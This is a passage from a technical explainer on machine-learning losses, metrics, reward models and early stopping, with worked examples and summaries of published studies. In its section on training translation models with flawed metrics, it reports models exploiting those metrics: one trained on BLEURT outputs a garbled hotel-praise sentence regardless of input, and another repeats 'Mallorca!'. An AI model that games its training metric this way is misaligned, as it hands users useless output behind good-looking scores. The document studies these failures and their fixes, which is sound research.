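| Liver metastases, CT | 0.607 | 0.586 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Glioma, MRI | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Glioblastoma, MRI | 0.634 | 0.631 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Four pathology datasets, mean | 0.671 | 0.679 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
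| Ten tabular datasets, mean | 0.785 | 0.781 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The new loss tracked the metric much better but did not consistently produce better rankings. A high correlation is unsurprising for a smoothed copy of the metric, so using the loss to choose among saved versions of a model is a more useful test. Choosing by the new loss instead of the C-index never lowered the test C-index by more than 0.011. Choosing by the existing losses usually reduced it only slightly as well, but the worst drops were 0.08 and 0.11.

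Chen and colleagues recommend their loss for large imaging models, where they think calculating the C-index frequently takes too much computation. Their loss probably saves less computation than they suggest, because computing a validation loss already requires a prediction for every validation patient, and calculating the C-index from those predictions takes little extra work.

### When a good score on one metric allows a bad score on another

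A developer may also use one metric to predict performance on another. *Beyond Surrogates* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) examines how large the regret (the shortfall from the best attainable score) on a second metric can be when regret on the first is small. Perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, because two items on the same side of the threshold can be in the wrong order without lowering accuracy.

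The same list can score very differently on two ranking metrics. NDCG, a common metric for search and recommendation, gives most weight to the top of the list. If a list contains one relevant item and 1,000 irrelevant ones, and the relevant item comes second, AUC is 0.999 but NDCG is only 0.63. For lists of n items with few relevant ones, Pu and colleagues bound NDCG regret by AUC regret times a factor that grows in proportion to n. They bound AUC regret by NDCG regret times a factor that grows only with the square of log n, so a good NDCG guarantees more about AUC than a good AUC does about NDCG.

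They also derive a guarantee on accuracy from ranking performance, but it holds only with a suitable threshold. Adding the same large number to every score leaves AUC and NDCG unchanged but can push every case above a fixed threshold.

Their experiment on MovieLens-1M, a collection of film ratings, fits the theory. Training with a loss that compares pairs of films gave an AUC of 0.9212 and an NDCG over the top ten of 0.2349. A loss over whole lists gave almost the same AUC, 0.9207, but a higher NDCG of 0.2434. Cross-entropy on each film separately gave lower scores on both, at 0.9047 and 0.2140. Their simulation also fits the theory but is weaker evidence, because they designed its errors to imitate each type of loss.

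In *On objective mismatch in molecular retrieval from tandem mass spectrometry* (2026), De Waele, Dembczyński and colleagues found a sharper conflict between two measures that might be expected to improve together. A mass spectrometer breaks a molecule into fragments and records their masses. From the resulting spectrum, a model predicts a fingerprint of 4,096 bits, each representing a chemical substructure, and software looks for the closest match among up to 256 candidate molecules. One measure is the similarity of the predicted fingerprint to the true one, and the other is the share of searches that rank the right molecule first.

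A small example from the study shows why they may not. Four candidates have the fingerprints 11000, 10100, 10010 and 11001, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40. To get the most bits right on average, a model should predict 10000, because only the first bit is more likely than not to be 1. That prediction matches none of the candidates, and under the usual similarity measure the most probable candidate, 11001, is the least similar to it. Rounding causes part of the problem, since the unrounded bit probabilities would rank 11001 first under cosine similarity.

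De Waele and colleagues used unrounded predictions for retrieval in their experiments, and the conflict remained. These are the results for a transformer network on the MassSpecGym dataset, with candidates of equal mass, averaged over five runs:

| Training loss | Right molecule first | Fingerprint similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on each bit | 15.5% | 21.1% |
| Focal loss (less weight on easy bits) | 17.0% | 21.3% |
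| Cosine loss | 14.3% | 21.9% |
| Overlap loss (trains on the similarity measure) | 9.4% | 22.1% |
| Contrastive loss (true molecule against other candidates) | 18.5% | 8.1% |

The overlap loss gave the best fingerprints but the worst retrieval, and the contrastive loss did the reverse. The pattern was similar on a second, larger dataset. Focal loss beat cross-entropy on both measures, so the trade-off is not universal. The contrastive figures come from two separately tuned sets of models, one for each column. The contrastive loss's low fingerprint similarity may be partly an artefact of rounding at 0.5, because this version of the loss depends on the direction of the predicted fingerprint but not its size.

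If the spectrum identifies the molecule with certainty, the same prediction is best for both retrieval and similarity. Otherwise, the two goals can conflict. According to the study, optimising similarity lowers retrieval performance by at most the smaller of p and (b − a)(1 − p)/(1 − b), where p is the probability of the most likely candidate and the similarities between candidates range from a to b. With similarities from 0.3 to 0.6, this limit is 0.075 when p is 0.9 and 0.40 when p is 0.4.

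Developers can sometimes reduce the conflict by changing what the model predicts. When the team switched to MAP4 fingerprints, which make the candidates easier to tell apart, retrieval with the overlap loss rose from 9.4% to 11.8%, still well below the 18.1% reached with the contrastive loss.

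## Training directly on the evaluation metric

Since cross-entropy can leave a gap between the loss and the metric, an obvious remedy is to train on the metric itself. Gradient descent can't use most metrics directly, but developers can replace the metric with a smooth approximation, or sample outputs from the model, score each one and train the model to make the high-scoring outputs more likely.

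### Smooth approximations

F1 jumps because each scan counts as either flagged or not flagged. *sigmoidF1* (Bénédict, Koops and colleagues, 2021) removes the jumps by letting a scan count as partly flagged. The loss passes the model's raw score z through an S-shaped curve, s = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(z + c))), where β sets the steepness and c shifts the threshold. An urgent scan with s = 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a true positive and 0.7 of a false negative. A harmless scan with the same s counts as 0.3 of a false positive. The loss is 1 minus soft F1, which is the usual F1 formula applied to these partial counts.

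Suppose a batch has two urgent scans with s = 0.8 and 0.3, and two harmless ones with s = 0.4 and 0.1. The soft counts are 1.1 true positives, 0.5 false positives and 0.9 false negatives, so soft F1 is 2.2 / 3.6 = 0.611. If training raises s for the second urgent scan from 0.30 to 0.35, soft F1 rises to 0.630, while ordinary F1 at a threshold of 0.5 stays at 0.667.

A steeper curve brings soft F1 closer to ordinary F1 but can weaken the training signal. If 100 urgent scans have s = 0.95 and 900 harmless ones have s = 0.05, ordinary F1 is a perfect 1, but soft F1 is only 0.79 because the harmless scans add up to 45 false positives. Tripling β raises soft F1 above 0.99. It also cuts the curve's slope at those scores to about a hundredth of its previous value, so a scan equally far on the wrong side of the threshold would barely influence training.

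Minibatches cause another difficulty, because F1 over a whole dataset is not the average of F1 over its batches. Some small batches will contain no urgent scans, and for these soft F1 and its slope are both zero whatever the model predicts. Bénédict and colleagues used batches of 256 and suggest that, ideally, one batch would hold the entire training set.

Bénédict and colleagues compared losses on four image and text datasets in which each item can have several labels. Soft F1 and cross-entropy usually gave the two best F1 scores, with soft F1 more often ahead. Cross-entropy had the highest score on one version of F1 for film posters and by far the best precision on a standard set of photographs, and they still consider it a good default. They used the same fixed threshold for every loss within a dataset, and tuning it for each loss might have narrowed the gap.

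Ranking metrics need soft ranks because ordinary ranks are whole numbers, which jump as scores change. Spearman's correlation, for example, compares two rankings of n items with the formula 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. A simple soft rank for item i, with score zᵢ, is 1 plus the sum of σ((zⱼ − zᵢ)/τ) over every other item j, where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) and τ sets the amount of smoothing. With τ = 0.1, scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5 get soft ranks of 1.27, 1.73 and 3.00. Raising the second score to 1.95 changes the first two soft ranks to 1.38 and 1.62.

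This method compares every pair of items, so the amount of computation grows with n². *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (2020) reduces this growth to n log n with a geometric method, which treats each possible ordering of the ranks as a point, fills in the space between the points, and finds the point in the resulting shape closest to the negated scores. *SoDeep* (2019) instead trains a separate network on synthetic data to imitate ranking. Software libraries now offer soft sorting, and *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026) points out that picking values from a softly sorted list also gives a soft median or a soft top-k.

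### Sampling outputs and scoring them

Smoothing is harder to apply to text. Translation metrics such as BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference, apply to finished sentences made of whole words. Developers usually train on these metrics by sampling translations from the model instead.

Let p(y) be the probability that the model produces output y, and R(y) the metric's score for it. The model's average score is

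J = Σ p(y) R(y).

The score of a given output is fixed, so only p depends on the parameters, and ∇J = Σ R(y) ∇p(y), where ∇ stands for the gradient. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇ ln p = ∇p / p, which means that ∇p = p ∇ ln p. Substituting this gives

∇J = Σ p(y) R(y) ∇ ln p(y).

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own outputs, so software can estimate it by sampling outputs, multiplying each one's log-probability gradient by its metric score, and taking the mean. This is the score-function estimator, on which REINFORCE is built. ("Score function" is the statistical name for ∇ ln p and is unrelated to the metric.) The software has to compute the metric but doesn't have to differentiate it.

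In *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) trained translation models on BLEU. They gave two reasons for going beyond cross-entropy. In cross-entropy training, the model predicts each word from the correct preceding words, but in use it must continue from its own words, including any mistakes. Cross-entropy also penalises errors word by word, which may correlate poorly with a score for the whole sentence.

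Their "risk" is the expected value of a loss such as negative BLEU, so minimising it is the same as maximising J. They illustrate it with three candidate translations and four models:

| | Score | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of candidate 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Probability of candidate 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability of candidate 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
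| Average score J | | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.83 |

If each candidate has its own logit, the derivative of J with respect to that logit is p(R − J). For model A, the three derivatives are 0.10, −0.10 and 0. A training step raises the first candidate's logit, lowers the second's and leaves the third's unchanged, because the third candidate's score equals the average, J.

A real sentence has too many possible translations to list, so Shen and colleagues sampled up to 100, removed duplicates and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. They put the human reference into every set, which guaranteed at least one high-scoring candidate. They started from a model already trained with cross-entropy and reported significant improvements on several language pairs.

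### Baselines

Estimates from a few samples can be very noisy. Suppose a model chooses between two responses with equal probability, and they score 10 and 11. The true derivative of J for the better response's logit is 0.25, but estimates from single samples look like this:

| Response sampled | Estimate from the raw score | Estimate after subtracting 10.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The one scoring 10 | −5.0 | 0.25 |
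| The one scoring 11 | 5.5 | 0.25 |

Both columns average 0.25, but with raw scores half the steps go the wrong way and every step is at least 20 times too large. The number subtracted is called a baseline. Subtracting any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled output leaves the average unchanged, because the average of ∇ ln p is Σ∇p, the gradient of the total probability, which is zero since the total is always 1. Common choices are the average score of the other samples for the same prompt and a prediction from a second network. Minimum risk training has a baseline built in, since its derivative contains R − J.

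### When good outputs are rare

Suppose a program scores a right answer 1 and any other answer 0, and the model gives the right answer with probability 1 in 1,000. A batch of 16 samples contains no right answer with probability 0.999¹⁶, or 98.4%. In that case all 16 scores are zero, and so is the update. Subtracting the average score as a baseline doesn't help, because the average is also zero.

A larger batch would be more likely to include the right answer, but the expected gradient would still be small. With scores of 0 and 1, J is the probability p of the right answer, and its gradient is p ∇ ln p. Cross-entropy training on the same answer uses ∇ ln p without the factor p, because the dataset supplies the answer.

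| Probability of a right answer | Chance that 16 samples contain none | Expected gradient, relative to cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 85.1% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 18.5% | 0.1 |

This is why training on a score normally starts from a model fitted by cross-entropy. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved more generally that the expected gradient for a prompt shrinks towards zero as the standard deviation of the scores does, even if the average score is poor. To rule out unlucky sampling as the cause, they ran small classification tasks in which they could compute the gradient exactly. Training on the score still made very slow progress on examples where all the labels the model rated likely were wrong, while models trained with cross-entropy learned them quickly.

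They also trained a small language model to answer questions about passages of text. The average reward on the training questions was 0.10 with reward training alone and 0.54 when a cross-entropy phase came first. Higher learning rates and more random sampling didn't help. A shorter cross-entropy phase, with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual steps, was enough to reach 96% of the reward that the full phase gave. The models were small even for 2023, and a stronger base model that already answers a question correctly one time in ten needs this phase much less for that question.

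A reward model can cause the same problem even if it ranks responses perfectly. Suppose a language model is likely to write one of three responses, A, B or C, where A is the best and C is the worst. One reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, and gives −1 to gibberish that the language model never writes. This ranking is correct, but the three likely responses get almost the same score. Another reward model scores them 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, which wrongly ranks C above B. If the three responses are equally likely, training with the second reward model pushes up the probability of A about 37 times as strongly.

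Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with a much less accurate one. The proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified model in which every output has its own parameter, but their experiments on ordinary language models with up to 8 billion parameters supported the theory. In some cases, training on a proxy worked better than training on the true reward, because the proxy gave likely outputs more widely spread scores. The best reward model also depends on the language model being trained, since different language models produce different responses. Accuracy still matters, because an inaccurate reward model can quickly push training in the wrong direction.

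### Translation models trained on flawed metrics

A strong training signal harms a model if the metric gives high scores to bad outputs. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known example. The researchers trained translation models with cross-entropy, then applied minimum risk training with six metrics, one at a time. The metrics included BLEURT and COMET, which are neural networks trained to predict human ratings of translations, and UniTE, which is similar. They also included BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in context, and BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model assigns to the text.

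The scores for English to German changed as follows by the time the metric used for training peaked. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

| Metric used for training | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% | +4.3% |
| COMET | −14.8% | −3.0% | +1.7% | +13.4% | +10.9% |
| UniTE | −31.7% | −11.5% | −0.4% | +2.7% | +19.1% |
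| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15.0% | −435% | −423% |
| BARTScore | −100% | −177% | −79.8% | −574% | −397% |

Training an English-to-German model on BLEURT raised its BLEURT score by 15% but made many of the translations useless. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the model produced the same garbled German praise for a hotel's location and staff, regardless of the English source. It produced a nearly identical sentence another 386 times. BLEURT gave the hotel sentence 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was the letter "a". Yan and colleagues suggest that the many hotel reviews in the training text made such sentences easy for the model to produce, while BLEURT's own training data made it score them highly. When translating from German to English, a model trained on BARTScore produced long repetitions of "Mallorca!".

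COMET and UniTE were much more robust. BLEU fell when the team trained on either of them, but the drop may partly reflect the model choosing different words with the same meaning. The experiment had no human ratings to check this. The rise in UniTE under COMET training is also weaker confirmation than a rise in an unrelated metric would be, because both metrics were built on the same pretrained language model and may miss the same errors.

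The team found two repairs for the BLEURT collapse. One added the ordinary cross-entropy loss on each token of the reference translation:

L = λ × (minimum risk loss) + (1 − λ) × (cross-entropy).

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable while BLEURT, COMET and UniTE rose. The other fix was to train on two metrics together, so that a sentence had to score well on both. Pairing BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET eliminated the mass repetition. The spread of outputs, measured by entropy, rose from 6.58 to 11.55 bits, the value for 3,003 different sentences.

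### Choosing and judging outputs with related metrics

A metric can lose value without any training on it. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term metric interference for cases where developers tune a system with one metric and then evaluate it with the same or a related one. In their main experiment, a translation model wrote 20 candidates for each sentence. Software scored each candidate with COMET, using the others as references, and kept the one with the highest average. The comparison is with the model's ordinary output, for English to Chinese:

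| Metric | Ordinary output | Chosen by COMET |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.2 | 88.4 |
| xCOMET, a related metric | 87.3 | 88.0 |
| BLEURT | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| chrF, which counts shared character sequences | 43.2 | 39.8 |
| BLEU | 44.5 | 40.2 |

The sentence-level results cast doubt on one explanation these totals allow, that chrF fell just because better translations used different wording. When the team compared a larger model with a smaller one, chrF and COMET usually moved in the same direction. After selection by COMET, however, sentences with no change in chrF still tended to gain COMET points. Selection by BLEURT also inflated COMET, though less. The team also found that selection distorted the relation between COMET and human ratings. At WMT24, an annual translation competition, a system that chose its outputs with COMET ranked first for all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but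 not according to human judges.

Switching to a different metric for the final evaluation is therefore insufficient if the two metrics have similar training data and design. In the WMT24 comparisons, two well-regarded alternatives matched human rankings no better than COMET did. Pombal and colleagues propose using several other metrics, and systems that COMET hadn't influenced, to estimate what the COMET scores would have been without interference. This helped only slightly. Interference was milder when they used a metric to filter training data, and most metrics then scored translations from the filtered data higher than those from a random sample.

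A metric can also stop being informative because the outputs have improved. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tested ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. When comparing pairs of summaries from models trained only with cross-entropy, ROUGE agreed with human raters about 57% of the time. On the better summaries from a model trained on human preferences, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the team's learned reward model agreed with raters 62% of the time. When the team selected summaries by ROUGE using best-of-N, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with the reward model.

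### Reward models as metrics

A reward model and a metric like COMET both take a model's output and return a score intended to match human judgement. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that they are essentially the same thing, and that two research communities are rediscovering each other's problems. Fewer than 10% of the citations in either field went to the other. One test measured how often an evaluator picked the translation that people preferred from a difficult pair. For English to Chinese, a small translation metric from 2022 was right 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger model. For Chinese to English, the metric was right only 59% of the time, against 77% for GPT-4o, so the case for specialised metrics depends on the task.

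Gehrmann argues that the two fields should share methods, but doesn't conclude that they should use one score for both training and evaluation. A measure that has served as a training target is less trustworthy as a test. Reward models also tend to cover many tasks and reflect one company's policies, such as which requests to refuse, whereas a good metric has a narrow definition that others can reuse.

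Training on a metric can still help, even when the metric is BLEURT. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) trained models on BLEURT to translate four languages into English. BLEURT rose by 11% to 80%, while BLEU fell for three of the languages, by 8 points for Japanese. The models did not collapse, which fits Yan and colleagues' finding that BLEURT was a safer target for translation into English than out of it. Human raters compared the new translations with the old ones for three of the languages, and preferred the new ones for coverage of the original meaning in 23% of cases and the old ones in 17%, with no difference in fluency. With at most 150 comparisons, that gap is about nine sentences and could easily be chance. A model trained on a smoothed version of BLEU did at least as well against the old model.

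Stiennon and colleagues have stronger evidence from human raters. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter summarisation model on their reward model's score, with the usual KL penalty. People preferred its summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only with cross-entropy. Some of the advantage came from writing longer summaries, and length explained about a third of it in a similar comparison between larger models. When the team relaxed the KL penalty in tests with an earlier reward model, the predicted scores kept rising after people had begun to like the summaries less.

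## Early stopping and the choice of checkpoint

A training run produces a series of models, and the last one is often not the best. Developers therefore save the parameters at intervals as checkpoints and use a criterion, such as cross-entropy or F1 on the validation set, to decide which one to keep. In early stopping, they also use the criterion to decide when to end the run.

### The patience rule

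The most common stopping rule has a setting called patience, the number of consecutive checks allowed without an improvement.

1. Train for one epoch, meaning one pass through the training set.
2. Compute the validation criterion.
3. If it beats the best value so far, save a checkpoint and set a counter to zero. If it doesn't, or only ties, add one to the counter.
4. Stop if the counter has reached the patience or the run has reached its maximum length. Otherwise, return to step 1.
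5. Load the saved checkpoint.

Suppose six epochs of training would give validation losses of 0.60, 0.52, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.47. With a patience of 2, training stops after the fifth epoch and the developers keep the model from the third. With a patience of 3, training reaches the sixth epoch and produces a model with a lower validation loss.

The rule combines the decisions of when to stop and which checkpoint to keep. Developers can separate these decisions by training for a fixed number of epochs, saving every checkpoint and ranking them afterwards. This takes more computation, but a temporary setback can't end the run.

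### Why stopping early acts as regularisation

Regularisation limits how closely a model fits its training data, in order to improve its predictions on new data. Early stopping has this effect because a model trained by gradient descent learns some things much faster than others.

Along a single direction in the space of parameters, a quadratic loss has the form L = (h/2)(w − w\*)², where w\* is the value that best fits the training data and h is the curvature. The slope is h(w − w\*), so a step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining distance to w\* by 1 − ηh. If w starts at zero, then after t steps it has covered this fraction of the distance:

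1 − (1 − ηh)^t.

After 10 steps, a steep direction with ηh = 0.1 is 65% learned, and a shallow one with ηh = 0.001 is 1% learned.

In linear regression, a shallow direction is one in which the inputs vary little, so the training data provide little evidence about the right value of w. Random errors in the labels cause variance in w\* proportional to 1/h, so the variance is 100 times as large in the shallow direction as in the steep one. Stopping after 10 steps keeps most of the reliable value in the steep direction and almost none of the unreliable value in the shallow direction, but the model also loses any real pattern in the shallow direction.

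Ridge regression achieves something similar by adding a penalty, (λ/2)w², to the loss. The minimum then moves to the fraction h/(h + λ) of w\*. With λ = 1/(ηt), the two methods compare as follows:

| Steps | Steep: stopping | Steep: ridge | Shallow: stopping | Shallow: ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 50% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 100% | 91% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99% | 63% | 50% |

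Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved that early stopping also performs similarly to ridge regression. With infinitely small steps, and with training time matched to the penalty in the same way, the stopped model's risk is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression.

No single ridge penalty reproduces the stopped model exactly. After 10 steps, the steep direction in this example would need a penalty of 0.054/η and the shallow one 0.099/η. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) used linear regression to test a method for recovering such hidden penalties. In that setting, theory predicts that the penalties depend on the data and decay during training. Adding the recovered penalties to the loss reproduced the weights of the stopped model.

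Explicit penalties can have an advantage over early stopping. According to *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025), a well-chosen ridge penalty can be nearly optimal for regression with very many inputs, while early stopping matches it only in degenerate cases, even with the best stopping time.

Early stopping matters more for classifiers that can separate their training examples perfectly. Once every training example is on the correct side, doubling all the weights makes every prediction more confident and lowers the training loss further, so the weights can grow without limit. But on new data, a prediction with a logit of 2 in the wrong direction has a cross-entropy loss of 2.13, and doubling the weights raises it to 4.02. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic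 Regression* that the excess cross-entropy risk of such a model goes to infinity if training continues forever, but approaches zero with suitable stopping and enough data.

### When loss and accuracy disagree

Because a model's loss can change without any change in its decisions, validation loss can get worse while accuracy stays the same. It can even get worse while accuracy improves.

Suppose two checkpoints each classify the same 10 validation cases into two classes. Checkpoint A gets eight right, giving the correct class a probability of 0.7 each time, and two wrong, giving it 0.4 each time. Checkpoint B gets nine right, giving the correct class a probability of 0.99 each time, and one wrong, giving it 0.001.

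| | Accuracy | Loss from correct cases | Loss from wrong cases | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 8 × 0.36 | 2 × 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Model B | 90% | 9 × 0.01 | 1 × 6.91 | 0.70 |

Selecting by loss keeps checkpoint A, while selecting by accuracy keeps checkpoint B. One case accounts for almost 99% of B's loss. If users see only the predicted class, B is the better model on these cases.

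### Calibration and refinement

B's loss is high partly because B is overconfident, which is often easy to correct after training. Cross-entropy splits into calibration error, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies, and refinement error, which measures how poorly the predictions separate the classes.

For the earlier group with 30% urgent scans, a prediction of 0.10 gave an average cross-entropy of 0.765. The KL divergence of 0.154 is the calibration error, and the remaining 0.611 is the refinement error. A more refined model might split the group into two halves, one with 10% urgent scans and the other with 50%. With correct probabilities for each half, the average loss would be 0.509.

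Temperature scaling is a simple way to reduce calibration error. It multiplies the logits by a single positive number, β, which developers choose to minimise the loss on held-out data. A value below 1 makes the predictions less confident. The order of the classes stays the same for each case, so accuracy doesn't change.

On the 10 cases above, the best β for model B is 0.37, which lowers its loss from 0.70 to 0.41. Model A is underconfident on these cases, and a β of 2.7 lowers its loss from 0.47 to 0.35. Scaling removes most of the gap, but A still has the lower loss because B's one mistake is also its most confident prediction.

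Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that calibration and refinement errors usually reach their minima at different times. In image classification, calibration tends to get worse first. Once a network separates its training images well, further training pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. This lowers the training loss but makes the network overconfident on new images, even while it is still getting better at telling the classes apart. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is therefore a compromise between the two errors. In a mathematical model of logistic regression, refinement got worse first when only a few inputs were informative.

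The proposed remedy is to fit β after every epoch, record the validation loss after scaling, and keep the checkpoint where this is lowest. The team tested it with two types of image network, ResNet-18 and WideResNet. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Each test loss below is an average over 10 runs, with temperature scaling applied to the chosen checkpoint in every case:

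| Network and dataset | Chosen by loss | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

The new criterion lowered the loss by about 3% on CIFAR-100 and made almost no difference on SVHN. Compared with selecting checkpoints by ordinary loss, it raised accuracy by about half a point on CIFAR-10 and barely changed accuracy on the other datasets.

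Berta and colleagues also tested two neural networks and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, on 196 tabular datasets. They used the selection criterion to choose both the checkpoint and the hyperparameters. Selecting by scaled loss helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but the results on smaller datasets were noisy, partly because small validation sets are easier to overfit. On average, ordinary loss reached its best value earliest, scaled loss later, and accuracy late in training.

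In the tabular experiments, the team always trained for the maximum number of epochs and chose a checkpoint afterwards. These experiments therefore support using scaled loss to rank checkpoints, but they don't test it in a patience rule.

### Ranking checkpoints and stopping the run

A criterion that ranks checkpoints well can still be a poor way to decide when to stop training. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated the two uses by training every model for its full planned length, then working out where a patience of 20 epochs would have ended the run.

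The study covered 26 tabular datasets and two image collections, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet-200. The tabular models had one hidden layer and between 0.3 and 50 parameters per training example, and trained for up to 20,000 epochs. The image model was ResNet-50, a deeper network. The team trained separate models with three losses:

- cross-entropy;
- PolyLoss, which here adds 1 − p to the cross-entropy, where p is the probability given to the correct class;
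- C-Loss, a smooth approximation to classification error that levels off for large mistakes, so that a single case cannot dominate the average.

They judged the models by accuracy, macro-F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, and MCC measures the correlation between predicted and true classes. For each metric, the validation criterion was either that metric or one of the three losses.

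The outcome was the gap between the chosen checkpoint's test score and the best test score at any point in the full run, as a share of the best score. If the best macro-F1 is 0.80 and the chosen checkpoint scores 0.60, the gap is 0.25. The team reported the 95th percentile, a gap that only one run in 20 exceeds. These are the results for models trained with cross-entropy, leaving out PolyLoss as a criterion because it gave similar results to cross-entropy:

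| Data and target metric | Ranking all: cross-entropy | Ranking all: C-Loss | Ranking all: target metric | Patience: cross-entropy | Patience: C-Loss | Patience: target metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, macro-F1 | 0.312 | 0.218 | 0.171 | 0.335 | 0.387 | 0.434 |
| Tabular, MCC | 0.165 | 0.129 | 0.107 | 0.185 | 0.279 | 0.324 |
| Tabular, accuracy | 0.125 | 0.193 | 0.104 | 0.171 | 0.163 | 0.198 |
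| Images, macro-F1 | 0.210 | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.210 | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Images, MCC | 0.083 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.083 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Images, accuracy | 0.183 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.183 | 0.016 | 0.030 |

On the tabular data, the target metric was the best of these criteria for ranking all the checkpoints but the worst when used with patience. Patience raised the gap for macro-F1 from 0.171 to 0.434, but the gap for cross-entropy only from 0.312 to 0.335.

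Apicella and colleagues point out that a gap can arise under patience because the criterion may pick a poor checkpoint from those reached so far, or because the run may end before better ones appear. Macro-F1 ranked complete runs well, so premature stopping is probably the main cause of its larger gap.

The likely reason is that the metric changes in jumps. A dataset of 1,000 examples has a validation set of about 135 cases. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.20 in one misclassified case, and this rises by 0.01 per epoch while all the other decisions stay the same. The loss on that case falls every epoch, but accuracy and F1 don't change for about 30 epochs, so a patience of 20 stops the run before they improve. A lucky early score can have the same effect, because later models may take more than 20 epochs to beat it.

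For the image models trained with cross-entropy, by contrast, cross-entropy was the worst criterion for both uses, and its gaps were the same with and without patience. This suggests that validation loss reached its minimum before the rule stopped training, but at a poor point for the metrics. Berta and colleagues' account of growing overconfidence would explain this. C-Loss avoids most of the problem because a few very confident mistakes have less effect on its average.

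The reversal did appear in images for macro-F1 when the team trained with C-Loss. Macro-F1 was the best criterion for ranking complete runs, with a gap of 0.037, but with patience-based early stopping its gap rose to 0.972, so some of the selected models were nearly useless. As a criterion, C-Loss had a gap of 0.246 for complete runs and 0.443 with patience.

With patience-based early stopping on the tabular data, validating with the same loss used for training gave the smallest gaps for macro-F1 and MCC with all three losses. C-Loss was always the best stopping criterion for accuracy, though sometimes only slightly. These patterns suggest stopping on a loss and then choosing among the saved checkpoints by the target metric. The study didn't test this combination, but it recommends research on rules that use separate criteria for stopping and choosing a checkpoint.

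The experiments used only one patience value, 20 epochs, which is very short for runs of up to 20,000 epochs. A longer patience would reduce the harm from premature stopping, and a patience equal to the full length of the run would eliminate it. The optimiser settings were fixed, and the study included no language models or other transformers. The tables report the 95th percentile, so they describe bad outcomes rather than typical ones. Even an ideal selection method would fall somewhat short of the best test score in a run, because that score is the highest of thousands of noisy scores and is therefore partly luck.

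### Epoch-wise double descent

Validation error sometimes falls, rises for a long time and then falls again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. A patience rule usually stops training before the second fall.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training labels replaced by wrong ones. Test error fell steadily for small networks as training went on. For medium-sized networks it fell and then rose, so early stopping helped. For large networks it fell, rose as the network came close to fitting all the training labels, and then fell again. With 10% wrong labels, the final error could be lower than the first minimum.

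*When and how epochwise double descent happens* (Stephenson and Lee, 2021) explains the second fall using the same formula for learning speed as above. Its model assumes that label noise affects the steep directions, while the shallow ones carry clean, useful information that the network learns slowly. In linear regression, by contrast, the shallow directions are usually the least reliable.

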